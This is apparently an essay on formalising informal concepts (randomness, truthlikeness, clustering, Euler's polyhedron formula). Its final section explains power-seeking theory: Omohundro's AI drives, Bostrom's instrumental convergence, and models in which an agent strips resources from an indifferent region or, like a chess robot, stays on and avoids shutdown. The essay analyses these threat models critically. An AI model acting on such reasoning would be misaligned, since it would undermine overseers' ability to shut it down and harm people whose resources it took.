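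Ville fixed this by letting the gambler vary the stakes. The gambler starts with 1 and never bets more than they have. The bets are fair, so the gambler's money at any point is the average of what they would have after one more head and after one more tail. Ville counted a sequence as random, relative to a betting strategy, if the strategy's winnings on it stay below some limit. He proved that for any property with probability zero, such as tails never taking the lead, some strategy wins without limit on every sequence with that property. He argued that the claim that no gambling system can beat the odds should cover systems that vary the stakes. Von Mises's informal reason therefore supported a stricter definition than his own.

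Von Mises accepted Ville's theorem and saw no need to change his theory. Wald complained that critics who had attacked the theory for excluding some sequences were now attacking it for not excluding enough. The two sides agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether a random sequence has to obey every law that holds with probability 1 or mainly the laws about frequencies, a question the informal meaning of "random" had apparently left open.

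In the 1960s the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf found a definition that dealt with Ville's counterexample. A sequence is random in his sense if it passes every statistical test that a computer program can specify. For each whole number n, the program lists starting strings that together have a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. A sequence fails the test if, for every n, it begins with one of the listed strings. For example, a sequence of all 1s fails the test that lists, for each n, the string of n 1s. *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020) describes this as the first definition to guarantee the standard statistical laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every sequence that is random in Martin-Löf's sense is also random in von Mises's sense with computable selection rules, but Ville's result shows that the converse is false.

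Other researchers arrived at the same set of sequences in different ways. One approach counts a sequence as random if no program much shorter than its opening stretch can print that stretch, and another uses betting strategies like Ville's. This agreement resembles the history of computability, but Claus-Peter Schnorr thought that Martin-Löf's tests were not computable enough, because a program can list strings without anyone being able to compute their total probability. Requiring computable probabilities leaves fewer tests, so more sequences pass them all. Researchers study many further definitions, and *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* observes that their reasons have moved away from the original aim of providing a foundation for probability.

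Probability theory hadn't needed a definition of random sequences as its foundation. Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms assign probabilities to sets of outcomes without specifying which individual sequences are random. *A New Start*, a chapter on Martin-Löf's definition, argues that almost none of the objections to von Mises were sound, but that mathematicians no longer needed to define randomness once they had adopted Kolmogorov's approach.

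Randomness is a mixed case. The idea that no gambling system works against a random sequence becomes exact when someone specifies what a system is, and there are several reasonable ways to do so. The resulting definitions largely agree, though. They all exclude 101010..., and under each of them a fair coin produces a random sequence with probability 1.

### Closeness to the truth

Popper thought that science advances by refuting theories, so he needed to explain how a series of false theories could be progress. The natural answer is that some false theories are closer to the truth than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) illustrates this with the number of planets, which is eight. The claim that there are nine is false, but it is much closer to the truth than the claim that there are nine billion.

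In 1963 Popper defined closeness to the truth in terms of a theory's consequences. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences and no false consequences that B lacks, and does strictly better on at least one of these counts. The definition gives sensible results for true theories. For example, it ranks "there are eight planets" closer to the truth than "there are between seven and nine planets", because the first implies everything the second does and more, and neither has any false consequences.

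In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that on Popper's definition no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. Oddie and Cevolani (2022) give the proof in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*, and the number of planets can illustrate it. Let A be "there are nine planets" and B "there are nine billion". A has a true consequence that B lacks, "there are fewer than a hundred". Both have the false consequence "there are more than eight". A therefore implies "there are more than eight and fewer than a hundred", which is false and doesn't follow from B. Because A's extra true consequence gives it an extra false one, A is not closer to the truth than B on Popper's definition.

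A also can't do better by avoiding one of B's false consequences, such as "there are more than a hundred planets", because it would then lack one of B's true consequences. An example is "if there are more than eight planets, there are more than a hundred". Logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false, so this one is true. It follows from B but can't follow from A, because A implies that there are more than eight planets and would then also imply that there are more than a hundred. The same two constructions work for any false A and any B that differs from it.

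Popper was tempted to judge how close theories are to the truth by comparing only their true consequences. By that measure, adding any claim that a false theory doesn't already imply brings the theory closer to the truth, so "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" counts as closer than "there are nine planets". According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), Popper eventually replied that his view of science needed only the intuitive idea of closeness to the truth, not an exact definition.

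This reply is better than it sounds, because the proof refuted a definition, and people are still as sure as ever that nine is closer to eight than nine billion is. But they lack a reason to think that this idea of closeness extends from numbers to whole theories, and later work made the extension look doubtful.

Tichý proposed measuring how much the world a theory describes resembles the real one. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A simple measure counts how many of these three a forecast gets wrong. Miller objected that the score depends on the choice of words. Call the weather Minnesotan if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and Arizonan if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. A forecast can describe the same weather by saying whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, and the actual weather is all three.

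| Forecast | Errors about hot, rainy and windy | Errors about hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | 1 |

The new words look contrived, but there is no logical reason to prefer the old ones, since one can define "rainy" from "hot" and "Minnesotan" in the same way. Defenders of the approach can reply that some properties are more natural than others, but they then need a way to tell which ones. For an unfinished science, this may be as hard as finding the truth.

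Philosophers also disagree about what a definition of closeness to the truth should respect. Popper and Miller start from general principles, such as that a true theory gets closer to the truth as it rules out more, so "there are 8 or 20 planets" is closer than "there are 8, or between 10 and 20". Tichý starts from judgements about particular cases, and in this case it is hard to see why ruling out 10 while keeping 20 is an improvement. Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, proved that combining a strong version of the resemblance approach with the demands of either of its two main rivals makes closeness to the truth trivial, as Popper's definition did.

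Popper's definition of closeness to the truth was meant to rank false theories against each other, but it can't do that, although it does rank true theories by how much they imply. The informal idea may well combine two separate ideas, accuracy and informativeness, since later definitions give them different weight.

### Clustering

Clustering means dividing items, such as customers or cells, into groups so that similar items are together. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, Kleinberg (2002) looked for simple properties that all clustering methods should have. He treated a method as a function that takes the distances between points and returns a grouping, and he proposed three axioms.

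- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number, as when one changes from miles to kilometres, doesn't change the grouping.
- **Richness:** for every possible grouping of the points, some set of distances makes the method return it.
- **Consistency:** if points in the same group move closer together or stay put, and points in different groups move apart or stay put, the grouping stays the same.

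Kleinberg proved that no method satisfies all three. For five towns, richness means that some table of distances makes the method put each town in its own group, and another makes it form two groups. Multiplying the second table by a large enough number makes every distance in it exceed the matching distance in the first. By scale invariance, the method still returns two groups. But going from the first table to the enlarged one only moves towns in different groups further apart, so by consistency the method should still put each town in its own group.

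Many readers took Kleinberg's theorem to mean that nobody can define clustering. In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David argued that the problem was how Kleinberg had written the consistency axiom. Intuitively, tightening the groups and moving them further apart should not make a grouping worse. The axiom also requires that no other grouping becomes better than it.

Suppose six tight groups of houses stand along a road at kilometres 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and are then moved to 0, 10, 1000, 1010, 2000 and 2010. No two groups are closer than before, and the division into six is as good as it was. But the groups now form three distant pairs, and many people would sort the houses into three. The axiom forbids a method that found six groups before the move from finding three after it.

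Ackerman and Ben-David therefore wrote axioms for a measure of quality, which scores a given grouping of a set of points. Their version of consistency requires only that the score not get worse when the groups become tighter and farther apart. A measure can satisfy all three restated axioms at once. One such measure picks a central point in each group, divides every other point's distance to the nearest centre by its distance to the second nearest, and averages the ratios. Lower scores are better. Changing the scale doesn't affect the ratios, and tightening and separating the groups can't raise them.

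The restated axioms were consistent but too permissive. They allowed a measure that doubles the score unless two particular points share a group, so Ackerman and Ben-David added a fourth axiom to exclude measures that depend on which point is which. Ackerman and Ben-David also admitted that they couldn't show their list was complete, because there is no agreed account of what clustering is.

In *Clustering Redemption*, Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018) agreed that the consistency axiom was at fault but thought that Ackerman and Ben-David had weakened it too much. Ackerman and Ben-David's restated axioms allow a different grouping to become the best even when the natural number of groups hasn't changed. Cohen-Addad and colleagues kept Kleinberg's requirement when that number stays the same and dropped it when it changes. Single linkage, a standard method that joins nearby points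 into chains, satisfies the amended axioms. The paper also shows that k-means, one of the most popular methods, violates Kleinberg's original axiom even on data with very clear groups.

An impossibility theorem shows that a set of assumptions can't all be true together, but not which one to give up. The informal idea may be incoherent, as "same size" was for infinite collections, or one of the axioms may overstate a sound intuition. One way to tell is to look for a case where the axiom gives a result that people who share the intuition would reject. The six groups of houses are such a case, so here the theorem mainly revealed a fault in an axiom.

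This doesn't mean that the idea of clustering was clear. *A Theoretical Study of Clusterability and Clustering Quality* compares several published, reasonable-seeming definitions of how well a data set divides into groups and finds that every pair conflicts. Nothing satisfies all of Kleinberg's axioms, so treating them as a definition replaces the idea with an empty one. The idea itself should probably be split into several, since choosing a grouping, scoring one and deciding how many groups there are seem to need different definitions.

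### What separated the successes from the failures

Popper's definition was as exact as Turing's, and Kleinberg's axioms led to much further research, so exactness and fruitfulness don't explain why some attempts succeeded. Confidence doesn't explain it either, since von Mises promoted his definition for decades.

Turing worked out more of his idea in ordinary words. He asked what a person can see and tell apart while calculating, and he built the answers into the machine. Popper moved much more quickly from "closer to the truth" to comparing consequences, without settling whether artificial ones, such as "if there are more than eight planets, there are more than a hundred", should count. Kleinberg turned a thought about whether a grouping gets worse into an axiom about which grouping is best. Von Mises left others to explain the word "rule", and hadn't considered gamblers who vary their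 stakes.

Simple examples could have exposed some of these problems sooner. The claims that the solar system has nine planets and that it has nine billion are both false, and the first is clearly closer to the truth, but Popper's definition doesn't rank it as closer. Yet Tichý and Miller didn't publish their proofs until eleven years after the definition appeared. Popper's principles came from thinking about true theories, and the definition worked well for those, but it also had to work for false ones.

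Agreement between independent definitions is a good guide to how well each idea fared. Definitions of computability agreed completely and definitions of randomness agreed partly, while later definitions of closeness to the truth and of clustering still conflict. This evidence takes time to gather because several people have to attempt a definition before anyone can compare the results. In 1963, Popper's definition of closeness to the truth was the only serious one, so there was nothing to compare it with.

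## Does proving theorems change the concept being studied?

Popper and Kleinberg wrote their definitions first, and the theorems that exposed problems with those definitions came later. Mathematicians also work the other way, starting with a proof, noticing that it fails for some cases, and adjusting the definition until the proof works. The finished theorem is then partly about a concept that the proof helped define.

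*Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), by the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos, is the best-known account of this process. It is a dialogue in which a teacher and pupils argue about a formula for polyhedra that Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750. The footnotes describe what real mathematicians had written.

### Euler's formula

Euler conjectured that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and a pyramid with a square base gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2.

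The teacher offers Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof, published in 1811. It treats the cube as hollow and made of thin rubber. Cutting out one face and stretching the rest flat leaves a network with 8 corners, 12 edges and 5 faces, for a total of 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. A diagonal is then drawn across each face. Every diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total is still 1. The resulting triangles are then removed one at a time, from the boundary inwards. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total doesn't change. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, which gives a total of 1, so the flat network's total was also 1. Putting back the missing face makes the cube's total 2.

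The proof depends on three assumptions, or lemmas: that the surface stretches flat once a face is removed, that every diagonal creates exactly one new face, and that the triangles can be removed in an order that keeps the total the same. All three hold for a cube, but at least one fails for some objects that people have called polyhedra.

| Shape | V − E + F |
|---|---|
| Cube | 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 |
| Cube with a cubic hollow inside | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 |
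| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 |
| Kepler's star polyhedron | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 |
| Small cube sitting on a larger one | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 |

Simon Lhuilier published the hollow cube in 1812–13, after seeing crystals enclosed in other crystals in a friend's mineral collection. Johannes Kepler had described the star polyhedron in 1619. Its twelve faces are five-pointed stars that pass through one another.

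### What can one do with a counterexample?

One of the pupils, Delta, denies that these shapes are polyhedra, a move Lakatos calls monster-barring. Delta says that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other. Delta excludes the star polyhedron because the edges of a proper polygon meet only at its corners, and the edges of a pentagram cross. Delta excludes the picture frame by requiring that through every point in space some plane cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon. Any plane through a point in the frame's hole cuts the frame in two polygons.

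Ernest de Jonquières proposed the rule about planes in 1890, and Lakatos notes that it also excludes some dented shapes that satisfy the formula. Richard Baltzer had gone further in 1860 and suggested calling a shape a polyhedron only if V − E + F = 2. Euler's conjecture is then true by definition and no longer gives any information about shapes.

Another pupil makes the star polyhedron fit the formula by counting differently. Each pentagram has five triangular points, so the pupil counts 60 triangular faces instead of 12 stars, with 90 edges and 32 corners. Corners minus edges plus faces is then 32 − 90 + 60 = 2.

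Beta accepts that the shapes are polyhedra and restricts the conjecture, a method Lakatos calls exception-barring. The conjecture now covers every polyhedron without hollows or tunnels. But the small cube on the larger one has neither, and its total is 3. Lhuilier and his editor were sure that Lhuilier had listed all the exceptions, but they had missed two tetrahedra joined along an edge (6 − 11 + 8 = 3), which Johann Hessel noticed twenty years later. Beta then restricts the conjecture to convex polyhedra, those with no dents. This is safer but excludes too many shapes that satisfy the formula. If you push in the middle of one face of a cube, so that the face becomes four triangles, the total is 9 − 16 + 9 = 2, although the shape isn't convex.

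In *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, the teacher finds the step of the proof that fails and makes it a condition of the theorem. A picture frame with one face removed won't stretch flat, so the teacher calls a polyhedron "simple" if it stretches flat once a face is removed, and claims the formula only for simple polyhedra. The stacked cubes are simple, but they break the second lemma, that a diagonal always divides a face. The top of the larger cube is a square ring around the smaller one, and a single line from the inner square to the outer one doesn't cut the ring in two. The teacher therefore makes this lemma a condition too, and calls faces that meet it "simply connected". The theorem is now that V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron with simply connected faces, which includes the dented cube that Beta had excluded.

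These conditions match the cases the proof covers more closely than the cases where the formula holds. Suppose the picture frame is sawn from one board, so that its front and back are each a single ring. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces, so the total is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The tunnel lowers the total by 2, and each of the two ring-shaped faces raises it by 1. The formula holds for this frame even though the frame violates both of the teacher's conditions.

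### Proof-generated concepts

Lakatos calls "simple polyhedron with simply connected faces" a proof-generated concept. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013) explains this as a definition that mathematicians need in order to prove a particular conjecture they consider valuable. Another of Lakatos's examples is Constantin Carathéodory's definition of a measurable set. Roughly, a set is measurable if it divides every other set into two parts whose sizes add up to the size of the whole. A reader who wants to know what it means for a set to have a size may find this definition baffling until they see the theorem it was made for.

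The new concept of a polyhedron excludes some objects that the old one covered, but it also includes new ones. A globe with a political map on it satisfies the teacher's conditions, with countries as faces and borders as edges, as long as no country or sea forms a ring around another. Cauchy's argument works on it, though nobody had thought of a globe as a polyhedron. One pupil calls the result an improved concept, and another calls it "a totally different, novel concept".

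Two of the tests for comparing a definition with its source give different results here. The definition fits the agreed cases, since the cubes, prisms and pyramids that Euler checked all satisfy the teacher's conditions. But someone who saw those conditions without the word "polyhedron" would probably think of a rubber ball with lines drawn on it rather than a crystal. By that test, the definition looks more like a replacement for what "polyhedron" meant than an account of it.

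A pupil called Pi thinks the change began earlier, with the people who offered the counterexamples. According to Pi, early geometers had only ordinary solids in mind, and for those the conjecture was true and the proof correct. Adrien-Marie Legendre's textbook of 1794 defined a polyhedron as any solid with flat faces, which covered far more than he intended. The critics then applied the word to shapes its users had never meant, which Lakatos calls concept stretching. On Pi's account, Delta was defending the original concept and only seemed to be shrinking it.

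If concept-stretching has no limits, it can be used to refute any statement. Kappa, the sceptic in Lakatos's classroom dialogue, says that two and two sometimes make five, because two articles weighing two pounds each, in a box weighing one pound, make a five-pound parcel. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, complains that Lakatos never distinguishes interesting stretching from merely vexatious stretching. Currie's best suggestion is that interesting stretching leads to interesting new conjectures, which he admits is hardly satisfactory.

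### Uniform convergence

Lakatos's other main example comes from calculus. In an 1821 textbook, Cauchy stated that if a series of continuous functions (roughly, functions whose graphs have no jumps) converges, its sum is continuous. Niels Henrik Abel pointed out that the series sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − … seemed to be a counterexample. Just below x = π its sum is close to π/2, but at π every term is zero, so the sum drops to zero.

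The powers x, x², x³, … are a simpler example of what goes wrong. Each of them is continuous between 0 and 1. As the power rises, the value at any x below 1 shrinks towards 0, while the value at 1 is always 1, so the limit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1. The values shrink more slowly the closer x is to 1. The value first falls below 0.1 at the 4th power for x = 0.5, the 22nd for x = 0.9 and the 230th for x = 0.99, and no single power is enough for every x below 1.

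Mathematicians now say that this sequence converges pointwise, because it settles down at each point, but not uniformly, because no single stage is late enough for all the points together. To prove that the limit doesn't jump at a point a, you pick a function late in the sequence and argue that it is close to the limit at a, changes little between a and any nearby x, and is close to the limit at x. The last step can fail if the sequence converges only pointwise, because the argument uses the same function for every nearby x, and how late that function must be can depend on x. Uniform convergence guarantees a function that is close to the limit at every point.

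Abel dealt with the problem by restricting the theorem to power series, which are sums of multiples of 1, x, x² and so on. As Currie says, this leaves out many functions for which the theorem is true. Philipp Seidel instead found the assumption that Cauchy's proof had relied on and made it a condition of the theorem. Lakatos covers this episode in *Appendix 1* (2012) of his book, and says in its summary that mathematicians seem to have discovered Seidel's method only in the 1840s.

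Cauchy may already have had something like Seidel's condition in mind, although it seems to be a clear example of a concept created by a proof. nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem* reports that Cauchy rejected the supposed counterexamples because he held that the series didn't converge everywhere. Lakatos himself argued that Cauchy had a different conception of the number line, on which converging "everywhere" was closer to converging uniformly. If so, the theorem was true as Cauchy meant it, and Seidel's condition recovered part of an old idea. The modern theorem is the same on either reading, so it can't show which is right.

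For later mathematicians, at least, "converges" split into two concepts, pointwise and uniform convergence. Textbooks today define them separately and state which theorems need which, and anyone who claims that a series of functions converges has to be able to say which kind they mean.

### Did the old word already have an answer?

Delta thinks the picture frame was never a polyhedron, while other pupils think it obviously is one. Both sides assume that the meaning of "polyhedron" already settled the question. But according to Waismann's idea of open texture, usage and the facts may leave a new case undecided. *Open Texture and Analyticity* quotes his thesis that most empirical concepts are "not delimited in all possible directions". If a cat suddenly grew to a gigantic size, one could call it a new species or a very strange cat, and past use of the word "cat" would not decide between them.

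Waismann thought that mathematical concepts lack open texture, because someone who gives the three sides of a triangle has described it completely. Shapiro disagrees and points to three-sided figures in curved space, where it isn't clear what counts as a straight side. He thinks ancient usage didn't settle whether a picture frame is a polyhedron, so later mathematicians had to decide this rather than find the answer in the existing concept. The philosopher Fenner Tanswell also holds that mathematical concepts have open texture, and takes this to mean that people can deliberately redesign them.

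If Delta is right, Euler's conjecture was true, but if the picture frame always counted as a polyhedron, it was false. If Shapiro is right, the conjecture was true of ordinary solids but had no settled truth value as a claim about all polyhedra until somebody chose a definition. Shapiro's view seems the most plausible for a word that people had learned from ordinary solids, though Legendre's explicit definition is some evidence that by 1794 the word had become broad enough to include the frame.

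Even the informal idea of computability, the clearest success among the older cases, didn't settle whether some functions count as computable. One such function gives the number of steps that the nth computer program takes before it stops, and has no value if the program runs forever. The modern definition counts it as computable because one can run the program and count the steps, even though one may wait forever when there is no answer. Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley object that a real method should also report when there is no value. No method can always do that, because no method can determine for every program whether it stops. According to Shapiro, nothing that mathematicians had said or done by the 1930s settled the question, and they kept the modern definition because it proved fruitful. The conclusion that Church and Turing captured a sharpened idea is therefore safest for functions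 that have a value for every input.

Shapiro and Roberts (2021) connect mathematics' resistance to open texture with the importance of proof and rigour in *Open Texture and Mathematics*. The polyhedron case fits this well. A vague word did no harm while people discussed cubes and pyramids, but they had to say whether a ring was a face once a proof depended on it.

### How far can one trust Lakatos's history?

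Lakatos admitted to tidying the history in his dialogue, which he called "rationally reconstructed or 'distilled' history". He put the real events in footnotes, which sometimes contradict the pupils. For example, Lakatos concedes in one footnote that Pi's claim about the early geometers is historically false, since Kepler had studied star polyhedra long before Euler, and adds that "actual history is frequently a caricature of its rational reconstructions". The class also works much faster than mathematicians did. Lhuilier's counterexamples appeared within two years of Cauchy's proof, but in *Proofs and Refutations (II)* Lakatos credits J. C. Becker with first pointing out the proof's hidden assumption, in 1869.

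Some readers concluded that Lakatos felt free to invent the past. Currie replies that the dialogue goes from simple cases to complex ones because that is a good way to teach, and that its mismatch with the footnotes matters little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) adds that in his later work Lakatos counted it against a theory of rationality if the theory made too much of the history of science look irrational, so he did want facts to constrain the philosophy. The footnotes are better evidence of how concepts change than the dialogue is. They show that de Jonquières and Baltzer redefined polyhedra to protect the formula, but they don't support any simple rule about how quickly a counterexample produces a new condition.

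Also, mathematics probably does not always develop this way. The teacher in Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* warns that proofs change conjectures mainly in young, growing theories, and that in mature ones the theorem may be just what people expected. Corfield, in *Argumentation and the mathematical process*, praises Lakatos for studying how mathematics develops but objects that his method accounts only for changes to a concept's definition and leaves out more fundamental developments. Turing's work is also a partial exception, because he based the limits on his machines on those of a person calculating on paper rather than on a failed proof. Kreisel's argument about validity likewise started from principles that people already accepted.

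### Reading the drafts

If someone has fitted a definition to a proof, the theorem is stronger evidence about the finished concept than about the original one. The theorem about simple polyhedra doesn't show that Euler had the concept of a simple polyhedron, since he never had to distinguish a cube from a picture frame. But it does explain why the formula worked for the solids he checked, so it is also some evidence about the original concept. That evidence is stronger if the theorem still covers more of the cases people originally cared about.

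A published theorem usually omits this history. As one pupil remarks in *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, the original conjecture and the counterexamples disappear from the finished product. Readers can recover them from earlier drafts, referees' reports and successive versions of a preprint. The clearest sign that a proof has changed the concept is a new condition in the definition whose only justification is that one line of the proof fails without it. This is especially suspicious if the introduction keeps the same everyday examples and nobody has checked them against the new wording.

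Where the author puts the new condition also matters. Readers of "All convex polyhedra satisfy the formula" can see that non-convex polyhedra have been left out. The same restriction is much easier to miss if the theorem reads "All polyhedra satisfy the formula" and a new definition of "polyhedron" appears a few pages earlier. People who quote only the headline will then apply the formula to picture frames. When a paper's title and main claim stay the same through several versions, readers should therefore compare the definitions line by line. If a new version covers something like the globe for the first time, or excludes an example that an earlier version used as motivation, the concept has probably changed.

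A definition that changed between versions may still be a good one, because authors revise definitions to fit the original idea better as well as to make a proof work. A condition is less likely to have been added only to make a proof work if it keeps turning up in theorems it wasn't designed for. Uniform convergence began as a repair to one proof, but it also lets mathematicians integrate a series term by term, which Seidel's repair had not required.

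## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

In the 2008 talk, Omohundro predicted that advanced AI systems would protect themselves, gather resources, improve themselves, work out exactly what their goals were, and guard those goals against change. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2007) called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". He allowed a few exceptions in the talk. For instance, a system might add a desire for revenge to its goals and let its rivals see the change, because this could deter attacks.

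The argument that a chess robot would resist shutdown is short, but it met strong opposition. Omohundro (2016) wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends, but that some adults at lectures stood up, red in the face, to object.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) turned the list of drives into a general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some aims would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's examples were staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive", because people have good reasons to file their tax returns but no drive to. Bostrom also cautioned that the argument for self-preservation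 assumes a goal that extends into the future, and that an agent that arrives late may find that others have already taken everything.

The thesis combines a claim about usefulness with a prediction about behaviour. Neither part specifies how to count goals, so "a wide range" could mean most of the goals one can write down or most of the goals people might realistically give a machine. Anyone who wants to prove the thesis has to choose a way of counting them.

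### Burning bits for energy

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) made an early attempt to replace what they called purely philosophical arguments with a mathematical model. Their model divides the universe into regions, and an agent acts in all of them at once. Some of its actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects its utility. They asked whether the agent would leave such a region alone, since people might live there.

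Their example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent wants only to have as many 1s as possible in its own region, which contains three 0s. A second region also has three bits. Using only its own region, the agent can burn one bit and flip another, which leaves it with a single 1. If it burns all three bits in the second region, it can flip all three of its own. The best plan therefore destroys the second region, even though the agent is indifferent to what happens there.

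Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved this in general. If the agent can extract resources from a region without a net loss, and can use them to get a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal plan extracts something from that region. This holds even if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as it cares less than it stands to gain. In the example, the agent gains two extra 1s, so the other region is unsafe unless the agent prefers that region's best state to its worst by at least that much.

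The proofs are easy, and the paper concedes that they will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. They are more useful as a reply to people who didn't, such as the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that space contains so many resources that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. In the model, abundant resources elsewhere don't protect a region, because the agent can take both. The agent leaves the region alone only if stripping it would use more resources than it yields, or if the agent cares about the region. It trades with the inhabitants only while trade brings in more resources than force would.

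The model assumes that extra resources never reduce what an agent can do, which is close to what the theorems conclude. It also places the agent outside the universe it acts on, so it can represent death only through a special rule that removes the agent's useful actions when some region enters a certain state. Benson-Tilsen and Soares called such devices somewhat ad hoc. Their theorems therefore concern resources much more than survival.

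### From options to POWER

Turner and colleagues used a model that has only states and the moves between them, with nothing labelled a resource. In their main example, an agent has three options from its starting state. One leads to a shutdown state that it can never leave, another to a pair of states on the left, and the third to a pair on the right. On the right, the agent can stay in either state or move between them. On the left, it can stay in only one state, called Left here. If it moves to the other, it has to return to Left immediately.

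The paper describes each policy by its visit distribution, which lists how often the agent will be in each state, with a visit t steps ahead counting as γ to the power t. When γ is 0.5, an agent that always stays in Left makes 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 discounted visits to it. One that starts in Left and alternates makes 4/3 visits to Left and 2/3 to its neighbour. A policy's value is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its number of visits. Two policies with the same visits therefore have the same value whatever the rewards are, so Turner and colleagues treat the different visit distributions as the agent's options. The agent has one option from Shutdown, two from Left and three from either state on the right. Alternating between the two states on the right is never the only best choice, because staying in the better one does at least as well.

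Counting options doesn't show how much they are worth. One philosophical view is that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and Turner and colleagues turned this into a formula by treating each reward function as a goal:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy for R, starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s at the start, because the agent collects it whatever it does next. The remaining steps have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step. POWER is how well the agent can do from a state, averaged over the goals it might have, if it always knows the best policy for its goal.

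Suppose the reward in each state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. After shutdown the agent gets the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so the POWER of the shutdown state is 1/2. On the right, the agent picks the larger of two rewards and keeps it. The larger of the two averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3.

In Left, the agent can also have the larger reward at the next step. But if that reward belongs to the neighbour, the agent has to spend every other step back in Left. The POWER of Left is therefore (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.61 when γ is 0.5. It is close to 2/3, as on the right, for an agent that cares about little beyond the next step, and falls to about 0.58 for a very patient agent.

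A patient agent's POWER hardly changes when it makes a move it can easily undo. Turner and colleagues proved that when two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, for rewards between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99 and an agent can step back and forth between two rooms, its POWER in one room is within 0.01 of its POWER in the other. Large differences come from moves that are hard to reverse, such as shutdown.

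An earlier rival measure, empowerment, is roughly the amount of information that an agent's actions carry about what it will observe n steps later. In a simple world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about. Turner and colleagues objected that someone has to choose n. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment keeps changing as n alternates between odd and even, while its POWER converges as γ approaches 1.

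### What does "most reward functions" mean?

POWER also depends on the choice of reward functions to average over. If shutdown is the only state with any reward, then shutdown has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues dealt with this by taking any set of rewards and considering every way of assigning them to the states.

For example, suppose the chess robot maximizes its average reward in the long run. It can't stay in Waiting, so only the rewards for Off, Checkers and Chess affect its choice. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to these three states.

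| Off | Checkers | Chess | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Accept shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Accept shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases, the same two thirds as when the robot's rewards were random. Any three different rewards give this result, because only their order matters and two of the three outcomes require staying on.

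The proof in the paper pairs up reward functions. Swapping the rewards of Off and Checkers turns any row in which shutdown is best into one in which the robot prefers to stay on. The first row becomes the third, and the second becomes the fourth. Two different rows never turn into the same row, so at least as many rows favour staying on as favour shutdown. This is what "most" means in the 2021 theorems. It guarantees that staying on is favoured in at least half of the rows where the choices differ, although here the figure is two thirds.

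This majority is a count, not a probability. The six rows are equally likely only if nobody has a reason to prefer one, and designers usually have such a reason. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that designers try to give an AI system a good reward function.

### The symmetry condition

Roughly, the pairing works only if the options after one choice contain a copy of the options after the other, so that swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. The choices must also lead to separate parts of the environment. If both conditions hold, then at every discount rate the choice with more options is optimal for most reward functions. It also leads to at least as much POWER for most of them, provided that the agent cannot return after making the other choice.

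The chess robot meets the condition. Going to Checkers and staying there is an exact copy of going to Off and staying there, and the robot also has Chess as an option. So even a robot that heavily discounts future rewards should stay on for most reward functions. It should still shut down for some, including the one in the original example when γ is below 0.5.

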